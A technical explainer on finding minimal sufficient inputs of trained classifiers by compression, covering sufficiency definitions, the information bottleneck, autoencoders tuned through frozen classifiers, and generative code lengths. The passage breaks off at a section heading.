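# Finding the minimal sufficient input of a trained classifier by compression

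## What makes part of an input minimal and sufficient?

A classifier is a trained network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a probability for each label on a fixed list. Much of the input usually makes no difference to the result. For example, a network for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, receives 784 pixel values and returns ten probabilities, but many of those pixels can change without changing the answer. Research on minimal sufficient inputs tries to find how little of an input is enough to produce the same answer. Researchers usually do this by compression. They place a second module, the compressor, in front of the classifier or inside it, and train it to discard as much as possible while preserving the prediction.

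People look for a minimal sufficient input mostly to explain a classifier's decision. Suppose a network still labels a photograph "dog" when only the snout and one ear remain. Those parts are then sufficient, and someone who suspected the network of relying on the leash in the background learns that it can produce the label without the leash. How much this explains depends on the definitions of "sufficient" and "minimal", which vary across the literature.

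"The same answer" can mean more than one thing. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give positive probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Compressing an image might leave the predicted label unchanged but lower its probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Some methods accept that, others require the probability to stay above a threshold, and others try to preserve the probabilities of all the labels.

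### What fills the gap

A network built for 784 numbers has to receive 784 numbers, so any discarded values must be replaced. The removal rule determines what replaces them. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Gur and Eliav, 2025) sorts these rules into baseline, probabilistic and robust ones. Let x be the input under study, S the set of parts to keep, and z another input that supplies the replacement values. A composite input takes its values from x on S and from z everywhere else, and the test is whether the classifier gives the composite the same top label as x.

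Under a baseline rule, z is one fixed input, such as an all-grey image, and S is sufficient if the label stays the same after that substitution. Under a probabilistic rule, z is random, and S is sufficient if the label stays the same with at least a given probability. A robust rule is stricter and requires the label to stay the same for every z in a stated range, such as every image whose pixels lie within a given distance of the original.

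A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how much these definitions can differ. Its output is the majority vote of three input bits, which is 1 for the input 111.

| Bits kept from 111 | Missing bits set to 1 | Missing bits set to 0 | Missing bits random | Vote is 1 for every completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | vote 1 | vote 0 | vote 1 in 4 of 8 cases | no |
| any one | vote 1 | vote 0 | vote 1 in 3 of 4 cases | no |
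| any two | vote 1 | vote 1 | vote 1 in 2 of 2 cases | yes |

The function and the input are the same in every column, but the number of bits needed depends on the filler and the threshold. If the vote must stay 1 for every completion, two bits are needed. If the filler is 1, none are needed. If the filler is random and the threshold is 0.7, one bit is enough because the vote stays 1 in three of the four completions. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes two bits necessary again.

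A baseline that mixes 0s and 1s can make one bit look sufficient and another not, even though all three bits count equally in the vote. With filler 100, keeping only the second bit gives 110 and a vote of 1, so the second bit looks sufficient. Keeping only the first gives 100 and a vote of 0, so the first does not.

Methods used in practice can also find that the empty subset is sufficient. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call a subset sufficient if the classifier's output stays above a chosen threshold when every other feature is replaced by its average over the data. If an input made entirely of averages already gets the decision, their method returns no subset. They reason that such a decision is a kind of default, which the model would reach for a vast number of inputs, so it is hard to say what in this one was responsible. They preferred averages to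 zeros because zeros changed the predictions more, which suggests that the zeros carried information. For text, a more natural replacement is sometimes the mask token, which marks missing words during the pretraining of many language models.

For a probabilistic rule, the distribution of the missing bits matters as much as the threshold. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) draws them independently and uniformly, as in the table. Other definitions draw them from the data, given the values of the kept bits. If the three bits always agreed in the data, fixing one would fix the other two, and a single bit would suffice with probability 1. It would suffice because of this regularity in the data, so we would learn little about the vote from the subset.

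*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, divides the cloud into regions and replaces the missing regions with patches from a bank of realistic ones. Xing and Lagniez are unusually explicit that a set of regions is sufficient only relative to the input, the division into regions, the replacement distribution and the threshold. The division matters because what counts as part of an input is a choice, and it can be a pixel, a word, a region or something more abstract. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) applies the robust definition to concepts in deep vision models, letting every free concept take any value from 0 to 1.

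Robust sufficiency implies the other two if the range of changes it permits includes the fillers they use. If the radius is small enough, no permitted change can alter the label, so the empty set also passes the robust test.

### Smallest, or merely unable to shrink

The whole input is always sufficient, so sufficiency is useful only when combined with a preference for smaller subsets. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish two forms of minimality. A subset-minimal explanation is a sufficient subset that contains no smaller sufficient subset. A cardinally minimal explanation has the fewest members of any sufficient subset. Every cardinally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal, but the reverse is not always true. For example, a rule might output 1 if the first bit is 1 or if the second and third bits are both 1. On input 111, the first bit alone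 is sufficient whatever values the other bits take, and so is the pair of the second and third bits. Both subsets are subset-minimal, but only the first bit is cardinally minimal. Finding a cardinally minimal explanation is intractable for neural networks in general, so most practical methods aim for subset-minimality or an approximation to it.

In the majority vote the two notions coincide, but the minimal sufficient subset is not unique. For the input 111, any two of the three bits form one. A method that returns one pair has chosen it arbitrarily, and a reader would be wrong to conclude that the third bit is irrelevant. The wording of the definitions makes this mistake easy. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes such an explanation as a minimal subset that makes the features outside it irrelevant to the decision, which is correct only while the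 subset stays fixed.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls a feature necessary if it appears in every minimal sufficient subset. In one example, a toy admissions classifier accepts Greg, who passed the entrance exam, had applied before, and has work experience. The exam and the earlier application are together sufficient, and so are the exam and the work experience. The exam is therefore necessary, but the other two features are not. The paper also proves that changing a single necessary feature while keeping the others fixed always changes the decision. In the majority vote on 111, no bit appears in all three minimal sufficient pairs, so no bit is necessary, and flipping any one of them leaves the vote at 1.

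If the kept part of an input must preserve the classifier's output under every completion of the rest, adding more of the input to a sufficient part leaves it sufficient. This can fail when the rest is filled in at random and the output only has to be preserved with some minimum probability. For example, the majority vote on input 110 is 1. If we keep only the first bit, the vote stays 1 in three of the four completions. If we also keep the third bit, which is 0, the vote stays 1 in only one of two. At a threshold of 0.7, the first bit alone is therefore sufficient, but the first and third bits together are not.

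The obvious check for minimality, removing one part at a time, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a rule outputs 1 when two bits agree, the input is 11, and removed bits are replaced with 0. Keeping both bits gives 1. Removing either one makes them disagree, so the output is 0 and the pair looks minimal. But removing both gives 00, which also outputs 1, so the empty set is sufficient and the pair is not minimal. Xing and Lagniez handle this problem by assuming that adding regions to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. They say that where the assumption fails, their check certifies only that no single region can be removed.

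All of these definitions concern one input at a time, whereas in classical feature selection one set of variables must serve for every input. For example, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, define the relevant variables as the smallest set of coordinates sufficient to predict the outcome across the whole data distribution. For the majority vote, that set is all three bits, because the third bit decides whenever the other two differ, even though two bits are enough for any particular input.

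### Counting bits in place of parts

Counting parts gives each part equal weight. A pixel that is black in every image counts as much as one that varies, and a blurred photograph counts as no reduction because it still occupies every pixel. Information theory provides another way to measure how much of the input remains.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. Three independent fair coin flips have an entropy of 3 bits. Their majority vote is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

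I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

In the majority vote, the first bit carries about 0.19 bits of information about the outcome, the first two together carry 0.5, and all three carry 1. The first two bits carry only 0.5 even though two bits settle the vote on 111, as found earlier, because mutual information is an average over inputs. Half the time the first two bits agree and determine the vote, and the other half they disagree and leave both outcomes equally likely.

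The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence between the classifier's output distributions on the original and compressed inputs is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. If a two-label classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 on the original input but 0.6 and 0.4 on the compressed one, the top label is unchanged, but the divergence is about 0.33 bits. A method that minimises this divergence therefore preserves the classifier's confidence as well as its choice. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

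The standard compressor in deep learning is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder maps an input to a code, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder approximates the input from the code. Training penalises differences between the input and this approximation, so an ordinary autoencoder is a poor guide to what a classifier needs. For example, the code must hold 3 bits of information to reproduce three random bits without error, but only 1 bit to give their majority vote.

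### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from this mismatch. Older theory of lossy compression requires someone to specify in advance which errors in the reconstruction matter, and they objected that an arbitrary choice of error measure is in effect an arbitrary choice of features. Their example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so if the words are what matters, one can compress far beyond the point at which the sound is recoverable. Their proposal was to let a second variable determine relevance. Given an input X and a label Y, look for a code Z, computed from X alone, that makes the following as large as possible:

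I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input, with the trade-off weight β setting the strength of the penalty. Tishby and colleagues instead put β on the label term and minimised I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so a large β means little compression in their notation but a lot in the version above. Both conventions are still in use; *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses the older one.

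Under the objective, a code Z is sufficient if it holds as much information about the label Y as the input X does, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It cannot hold more, because Z depends on Y only through X. Among sufficient codes, the minimal ones have the lowest I(Z;X). Statisticians had long studied exact versions of this, called minimal sufficient statistics. But most distributions do not have a minimal sufficient statistic, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the bottleneck as the response to this problem.

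For a deep network neither term is computable directly. The first involves the true distribution of labels given a code, and the second involves the overall distribution of codes, and both require an integral over all possible inputs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each with a stand-in. A decoder network q(y|z) predicts the label from the code. Since a KL divergence is never negative, using q in place of the true distribution can only underestimate I(Z;Y). A fixed distribution r(z), in their experiments a standard Gaussian, replaces the overall distribution of codes, and by the same argument this can only overestimate I(Z;X). Put together, the two bounds give a quantity that training can minimise, averaged over the examples:

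loss = −log q(y|z) + β KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second measures how far the code for this input departs from the fixed distribution r. If every input produced exactly r, the code would hold no information about the input and the penalty would be zero. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for the code, then adds random noise scaled by that spread, which lets gradients pass through the random step. Replacing the label with the input itself and setting β to 1 gives the variational autoencoder, a widely used autoencoder with a noisy code.

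On MNIST, the method had an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for a plain network. The best results came when the upper bound on the code's information about the image was between 10 and 100 bits. The error rate rose sharply when β passed roughly 0.01. By then the code held less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart.

### Why the shortest description explains nothing

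Those 3.3 bits are enough to write down the digit's name and nothing more, and this is a problem for anyone who hopes to read an explanation off the bottleneck. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, worked out what happens when the label is a function of the input. Z cannot hold more information about Y than about X, and it cannot hold more about Y than Y's own entropy. For any β between 0 and 1 it follows that

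I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

and the code Z = Y, a plain copy of the label, reaches this upper limit. The majority vote shows it in numbers, here with three random bits as input and β = 0.1.

| What the code contains | I(Z;X), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three bits | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| always bits 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| two bits that agree, chosen for each input | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
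| the vote itself | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The third row is the closest thing in the table to an explanation. It identifies two bits of the actual input that determine the outcome, and it takes 2.5 bits because the code must also record which two they are. This figure assumes the encoder keeps bits 1 and 2 whenever all three agree. The last row takes fewer bits and scores higher, but the receiver learns only that the vote was 1, which they already knew.

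Changing β does not help. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a bottleneck network on MNIST across a range of values and found only three outcomes: no compression, ten tight clusters with one for each digit, and total collapse. Penalizing the square of I(Z;X) instead produced intermediate solutions, but the groupings were arbitrary. One run put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another, and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently. They do not claim that every optimal code is this uninformative. More informative codes may have the same score, but the objective does not favor them.

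The result applies to any trained classifier that adds no randomness of its own, even one trained on noisy human labels, because its top label is always a function of its input. Little changes if the aim is to preserve the full list of probabilities instead. Tishby and colleagues showed that, under their objective, the penalty for giving two inputs the same code depends on the KL divergence between their label distributions. Inputs with identical predictions can therefore share a code without penalty, and the shortest sufficient code is the list of probabilities.

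A useful method therefore has to restrict the form of what it keeps. One option is a selector that can only keep or drop original parts. It cannot write the label into the output directly, but its choice of parts can still give the label away, a problem called leakage. Another option is to let the compressor redraw the input but pass the result to a classifier with fixed parameters, so the message must take a form that this classifier can already use. A third is to let the compressor only add noise to the original values. Under any of these restrictions, the shortest permitted description takes more bits than the label, and what we can learn about the classifier from the extra bits depends on the restriction.

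## How does a frozen classifier teach an autoencoder what to keep?

A trained classifier can supply the training signal for an autoencoder placed in front of it. The autoencoder reconstructs an input, the classifier labels the reconstruction, and the error in that label determines how the autoencoder's parameters change. The classifier is frozen, meaning its own parameters stay fixed. Palacio, Folz and colleagues used this arrangement in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018) to study how much of a photograph five image classifiers use.

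### Training the decoder through the classifier

Their autoencoder was SegNet, which consists of two copies of the classifier VGG-16, the second with its layers in reverse order. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which means it slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. SegNet's encoder shrinks these maps to 1/32 of the image's width and height in five steps of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The decoder then enlarges the maps back into an image.

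Training had two stages. In the first, the encoder and decoder learned to copy photographs from Flickr, and the loss was the squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. In the second, Palacio and colleagues attached a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and minimised

L( f(D(E(x))), y )

over the parameters of the decoder D alone. Here E is the encoder, f the frozen classifier, y the correct label of the photograph x, and L the classification loss. Backpropagation first computes how a small change in each pixel of the copy would affect the loss. It then carries this gradient back into the decoder, whose parameters shift so that the next copy is easier for the classifier to label correctly. The encoder kept the parameters it had learned from copying, because updating the decoder alone gave the best results.

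The table gives the percentage of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs that each classifier labelled correctly. LeNet-5 is a small early design, included as a lower bound. The other four were among the most accurate networks of their time.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Plain copies | Copies after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32.30 | 31.08 | 34.85 |
| AlexNet | 54.96 | 51.89 | 56.13 |
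| VGG-16 | 71.35 | 67.59 | 71.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02 | 71.19 | 74.94 |
| Inception v3 | 77.12 | 74.42 | 76.71 |

The plain copies differ very little from the originals, but every classifier loses between 1.2 and 3.8 points on them. Fine-tuning recovers most of the loss for Inception and raises the other four classifiers above their scores on the originals.

Each fine-tuned decoder also leaves different visible marks. AlexNet's copies have a pink hue, while Inception's copies lose their blues and take on a yellow-brown tint. The decoders for ResNet and Inception brighten dark areas and darken bright ones, and the copies for AlexNet and ResNet are covered in a fine checkerboard pattern. VGG's copies change least.

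Fine-tuning also made the copies more resistant to noise. When Palacio and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, passing the noisy photographs through the plain autoencoder lowered the classifiers' accuracy, while passing them through the fine-tuned ones raised it at every noise level. AlexNet alone became less accurate than LeNet-5 at a noise strength of 0.3, but with its fine-tuned autoencoder it stayed more accurate. The decoders therefore learned to suppress added noise that hinders classification, but the test gives little evidence about which parts of a clean photograph a classifier ignores.

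### Is the copy minimal?

Palacio and colleagues interpret each set of copies as the part of the input that the classifier uses. That interpretation is correct only if fine-tuning discards whatever the classifier ignores, but the objective doesn't reward discarding it. A decoder that reproduces an irrelevant background perfectly has the same loss as one that blurs it.

Fine-tuning does not change the encoder, so the encoder's output holds exactly as much information as before. Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2021), who adapted the method to time series in *TSInsight*, objected that tuning only the decoder changes the output but does not teach the network to compress the signal.

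SegNet is also much less of a bottleneck than its smallest maps suggest. Whenever the encoder keeps the largest of four values, it also records which of the four positions the value came from, and it sends these pooling indices directly to the corresponding layer of the decoder. The indices allow the copies to be accurate to the pixel. Each index takes up to 2 bits. The first pooling layer outputs 64 maps, each with a quarter as many positions as the image has pixels, so its indices alone can take up to 32 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour photograph. The indices cannot contain more information than the photograph, but a channel that wide does not force the network to leave anything out.

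*Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same group, formally defines the signal a classifier uses. The signal is a version of the input that gets the same label and shares less information with the original than the original shares with itself. Any slightly degraded copy that keeps the label meets this definition, so a signal must be sufficient but need not be minimal.

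Even sufficiency is only approximate here, because the training loss uses the correct label rather than the classifier's original prediction. If ResNet mistakes a wolf for a husky, the decoder can lower the loss by redrawing the wolf so that ResNet classifies it correctly. ResNet's accuracy can therefore be the same before and after compression even if many individual predictions change.

### What the decoder adds

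A copy cannot contain more information about the label than the photograph it comes from, so when ResNet does better on the copies than on the originals, the decoder must have put some of that information into a form that ResNet handles better. The decoder therefore strengthens helpful signal as well as removing detail, and we cannot tell from the accuracies how much of each it does.

In *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) applied the same scheme to sentences, where its effect is easier to see. They first trained an autoencoder to reproduce sentences with 99% of the words correct, then tuned its decoder through a frozen classifier. Choosing a word is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so they computed the gradients through a smooth approximation of the choice. One film review in their data ends "it's so clever you want to hate it". After tuning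 for a classifier that averages a sentence's word vectors, the decoder produced "hate" eight times in a row for this review.

The repetition reflects that classifier's averaging, in which each further "hate" pulls the result towards the negative label. The decoder for a convolutional classifier did not repeat words, and Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute the difference to max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response of each filter. But seven of the eight "hate"s were not in the review, so a reader who took the output for a subset of the input would be mistaken about what the classifier had received.

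In a second experiment, Pfeiffer and colleagues trained the decoder towards the wrong label, with a penalty that kept the average word vector close to that of the original sentence. The frozen sentiment classifier then gave the wrong label to 98% of the test sentences. A decoder trained this way can evidently add evidence for a label that the input does not support. The decoder uses the same ability when the target is the correct label, but this is harder to notice.

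The checkerboards in the image experiments may come from the training procedure rather than from what the classifier needs. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced such patterns in generated images mainly to transposed convolution, which many decoders use to enlarge their feature maps. In a forum thread, *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacts explain this?*, a co-author of the 2018 study replied that SegNet enlarges its maps by unpooling instead. The questioner pointed out that computing gradients through a convolutional layer is itself a transposed convolution, so training through the frozen classifier could still produce the pattern. Weber, Renggli and colleagues (2019), in *Observer Dependent Lossy Image Compression*, saw similar checkerboards after training through a frozen VGG-16 and also attributed them to the gradient computation.

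### Does ResNet use less than a tenth of the image?

Palacio and colleagues also gave each classifier the copies made for the others. The table below lists the classifier the decoder was tuned for in the rows and the classifier that labelled the copies in the columns. Values are again per cent correct.

| Decoder tuned for | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
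| LeNet-5 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| AlexNet | 2.1 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 53.8 | 9.3 |
| VGG-16 | 29.3 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Inception v3 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 45.6 | 76.7 | 45.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 7.1 | 72.5 | 74.9 |

Their best-known conclusion, that a network like ResNet can use less than 10% of its input, is based on the bottom row. They divided each accuracy by the lower of the two classifiers' own accuracies and interpreted the ratio as a share of the input signal. For VGG on ResNet's copies, the ratio is 7.1/71.6, or just under 0.10.

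Inception's result on the same copies is hard to reconcile with that. It labels 72.5% of them correctly, retaining 94% of its accuracy on the original photographs, and AlexNet retains 90% of its own. The copies must therefore still contain most of the information these two networks need. VGG may be failing because the copies differ from the images it was trained on. Its accuracy also collapses on AlexNet's copies, the other set with a checkerboard pattern, and so does LeNet's.

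One way to separate missing information from unfamiliar appearance is to retrain the failing network on the altered images. Chamain, Racapé and colleagues did this in *End-to-end optimized image compression for machines, a study* (2020), where they continued training an object detector on compressed photographs without changing the photographs. The detector's accuracy rose, most of all on heavily compressed images, so part of the initial loss had come from unfamiliarity. Palacio and colleagues did not retrain VGG on ResNet's copies, so we can't use the 7.1% to measure what the copies lack.

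ResNet may use far less than a tenth of the information in a photograph, since ten bits are enough to name one of 1,000 labels and an uncompressed image takes more than a million. But the 10% figure has no clear meaning as a share of the information, because it comes from accuracy on copies made for another classifier, which doesn't measure bits.

Their other measure, normalised mutual information, is mutual information rescaled to a fixed range. For a pair of images, it indicates how well the pixel values in one predict the values at the same positions in the other. The plain copies scored highest against the originals, followed by the copies for VGG, Inception, LeNet, ResNet and AlexNet, in that order. Palacio and colleagues take this as further evidence that the classifiers use different amounts of the input, and they note that the order does not follow accuracy or network size.

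A pattern drawn over a photograph also lowers this score, even if every detail remains visible underneath. The two lowest-scoring networks, ResNet and AlexNet, are the only ones whose copies have checkerboard patterns. Their copies of unrelated photographs also had comparatively high mutual information with each other, as one would expect if the decoder adds the same pattern to every image. The score is also a poor predictor of how well other networks classify the copies. Inception's copies score higher than ResNet's, yet ResNet correctly classifies only 45.4% of Inception's copies, while Inception correctly classifies 72.5% of ResNet's.

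### Penalising what the compressor keeps

The obvious remedy for the missing pressure is to add a penalty. Siddiqui and colleagues first tried the 2018 scheme on sensor data and other time series and found that it told them nothing interesting about what the classifier preferred. They then trained both encoder and decoder with two extra terms:

loss = L( f(x̂), y ) + γ ‖x − x̂‖² + β ‖x̂‖₁

Here x̂ is the redrawn series. The last term, the sparsity term, sums the absolute values of the output, which pushes the output to zero wherever the classifier doesn't need it. The middle term keeps the rest of the output aligned with the input, because with the sparsity term alone the output lost that alignment.

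They evaluated the method by keeping only the time points of the original series where the output was largest and suppressing the rest. The classifier stayed clearly more accurate than with competing methods on four of eight datasets. Training failed to converge in many cases, and they had to choose β and γ largely by hand, because a larger β makes the explanation sparser but the classifier less accurate. The penalty also depends on the size of the values rather than the information they carry, so a constant reading of 5 is penalized more than one that fluctuates near 0.1, even though the constant reading is less informative.

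Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, penalise information directly. Their purpose is privacy. Someone who submits a photograph to one model may not want other models to be able to use it, so the redrawn image should work for a designated classifier and no other. The encoder turns the image into 512 noisy numbers, and the decoder turns these into a new image x̂. The loss is

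loss = −log f_y(x̂) + λ KL( p(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) )

where f_y(x̂) is the probability that the frozen target classifier gives to the correct label. N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian. This is the loss of the deep variational bottleneck, with the frozen classifier in place of the trainable label decoder. No term rewards resemblance to the original image.

After a warm-up period, a mask also sets some of the 512 numbers to zero. Each number's score is the average of two quantities, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The first is the number's share of the KL term, which measures how far it departs from pure noise. The second is the average size of the gradient of the classification loss with respect to that number, which measures how strongly the target classifier's result depends on it. The mask keeps every number whose score reaches a set fraction of the highest score. Guo and colleagues use the same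 mask for all images and recompute it every five passes through the training data.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 labels, where random guessing is right 1% of the time. They used each of four classifiers in turn as the target.

| Target classifier | Target, original images (%) | Target, redrawn images (%) | Best of the other three, redrawn images (%) |
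|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 85.46 | 70.12 | 1.18 |
| DenseNet121 | 83.61 | 68.57 | 1.57 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.34 | 72.23 | 1.02 |
| VGG16 | 76.62 | 67.90 | 1.01 |

The target loses 9 to 16 points, while the other three classifiers do no better than guessing. The mask contributes little to this separation. With ResNet152 as the target, the others averaged 1.23% without the mask and 1.01% with it. The target's accuracy rose from 67.44% to 70.12% with the mask, but the masked version also trained for 45 passes instead of 30. Guo and colleagues report no run without the KL penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty causes the separation. In the 2018 experiment, which had no such penalty, VGG also scored only 1.0% on AlexNet's copies.

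Guo and colleagues interpret the redrawn image as one whose useful cues suit a single classifier. Another possibility is that the encoder does the classifying. It has the architecture of an image classifier and trains on the correct labels, so it could recognise the object and have the decoder produce whatever pattern makes the target classifier return the correct label. This would satisfy the objective with fewer than 7 bits, and it would be a very direct form of leakage.

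Two of their results fit this possibility. First, the four targets differ by almost 12 points on the original images but by only about 4 on the redrawn ones, so a component common to all four runs may be setting the limit. Second, on CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, a target that only had to separate living from non-living things was right on 96.75% of the redrawn images. A ten-class classifier scored 17.64% on the same images, while knowing only whether each image showed an animal or a vehicle and guessing a class within that group would score 20%. The published tests do not rule out that the encoder passes on little besides the label, but neither result proves it.

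The redrawn images still contain label information, even though the other classifiers score low on them. The target labels about 70% of them correctly, so anyone with a copy of the target can do the same, and a new classifier trained on redrawn images might learn to. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an adversary who retrains, and they claim no formal privacy guarantee.

### Codecs trained through frozen networks

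Engineers who compress images for machines have trained codecs in a similar way. A codec is an encoder and decoder with a bit stream between them, so the number of bits is known. Weber and colleagues trained one through a frozen VGG-16 by minimising the squared differences between VGG's internal responses to the original and decoded images, at one early layer and one deep layer. The codec's loss used no labels. The codec's architecture fixes the bit rate, and the lowest setting is 0.125 bits per pixel, or about one kilobyte for a 256 by 256 image.

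At that rate, VGG-16 correctly labelled 60.1% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 38.0% when the same codec was trained for human viewers and 70.9% on the original images. Accuracy also improved for networks not used in training, such as ResNet-50, which reached 60.9% instead of 43.1%.

This transfer is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found, and the choice of layers probably explains some of the difference. Weber and colleagues found that matching only a deep layer worked best for VGG-16 but transferred less well to other networks. They suspect such a codec overfits to the network used to train it. Matching an early layer as well keeps the decoded image closer to the edges and colours of the original, which leaves less room for patterns that only one network responds to.

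A compressor with few adjustable parameters has less room to specialise in one classifier. JPEG rounds the frequencies in each block of eight by eight pixels according to a table of 64 numbers. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) describes tables optimised for one classifier, MobileNetV3, that also raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Codecs with millions of parameters trained on a task loss are less portable. They need retraining for every new task and model, according to *Training-Free Adaptive Quantization for Variable Rate Image Coding for Machines* (2025).

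Other codecs are trained with a loss that includes the number of bits. Chamain and colleagues minimised the error of a frozen object detector plus β times the estimated length of the bit stream, with no term for visual quality. At the same bit rate, the detector did considerably better than with the codec's original parameters, and the decoded images emphasised features that help detection. In *You've Seen Enough*, Pham-Dinh, Nami and colleagues (2026) trained a codec through a frozen network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They set a target for visual quality and penalised the codec for exceeding it. This took about 23% fewer bits, at equal labelling accuracy, than simply adding up the terms for bits, visual error and labelling error.

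Pham-Dinh and colleagues also mapped where the bits went in one such scene. Their codec used more bits on vehicles, poles and the outlines of objects, and fewer on road and sky, than the codecs without a quality cap. The map shows which regions take many bits to encode. Those are not always the regions the network depends on, so the map may not explain the network's output. A codec needs almost no bits for what it can predict, so a stretch of road that looks the same in every training image takes very few, even if the network could not label the scene without it.

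## How can inputs be simplified by counting bits?

A model that assigns probabilities to images can measure an image's length in bits, as a codec does, but without producing a bit stream. *When less is more* (Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues, 2022) uses this measurement in SimpleBits, a method that redraws an image so that it takes as few bits as possible while remaining useful to a classifier.

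### Code length from a generative model

A generative model learns how the images in a collection are distributed, and some kinds give every possible image x an explicit probability p(x). By a result of Claude Shannon's, a code built from these probabilities can represent x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so probable images get short codes. Dividing by d, the number of values in the image, makes images of different sizes comparable:

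bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

A model of black-and-white images with four pixels in a row might give the first pixel an even chance of being black or white, and each later pixel a probability of 7/8 of matching the one before it. An all-black row then has probability 1/2 × (7/8)³, or about 0.33, so its code takes 1.58 bits, or 0.39 per pixel. A row that alternates between black and white has probability 1/2 × (1/8)³ = 1/1024, so its code takes 10 bits, or 2.5 per pixel. Listing the pixels directly would take 1 bit per pixel.

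The all-black row and smooth photographs take few bits because the model can predict each pixel from the previous one. The alternating row is as easy to describe in words as the all-black row, but it takes six times as many bits because the model can't represent alternation.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured real images this way in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They trained PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, on CIFAR-10. They converted every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 3,072, and the uncompressed size is 8 bits per dimension. The last column gives their averages multiplied by d.

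| Images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| A single colour | 0.25 | 770 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.55 | 1,690 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, in grey) | 0.83 | 2,550 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 1.19 | 3,660 |
| CIFAR-10 (test images) | 2.21 | 6,790 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 25,250 |

These lengths depend on the model. Three 8-bit numbers, or 24 bits, are enough to specify a single colour, but PixelCNN++ uses about 770 bits. For noise, it uses more bits than the uncompressed size.

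To isolate the effect of complexity, Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left. Glow, a different kind of generative model, assigned the images steadily higher probabilities as the blocks grew.

Researchers first noticed this pattern when they tried to detect unfamiliar inputs by their low probability. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's own images, so the method fails on them. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same problem in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

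Trained networks have been observed to give simple images short codes, and SimpleBits relies on this pattern. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) derives it from Shannon's source coding theorem, according to which no lossless code can be shorter on average than the entropy of the data. But the theorem only concerns averages, so it can't determine which individual images get short codes. If blank images never occur in a collection, an ideal model of that collection would give them almost no probability and therefore very long codes.

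### Simplifying images while the classifier trains

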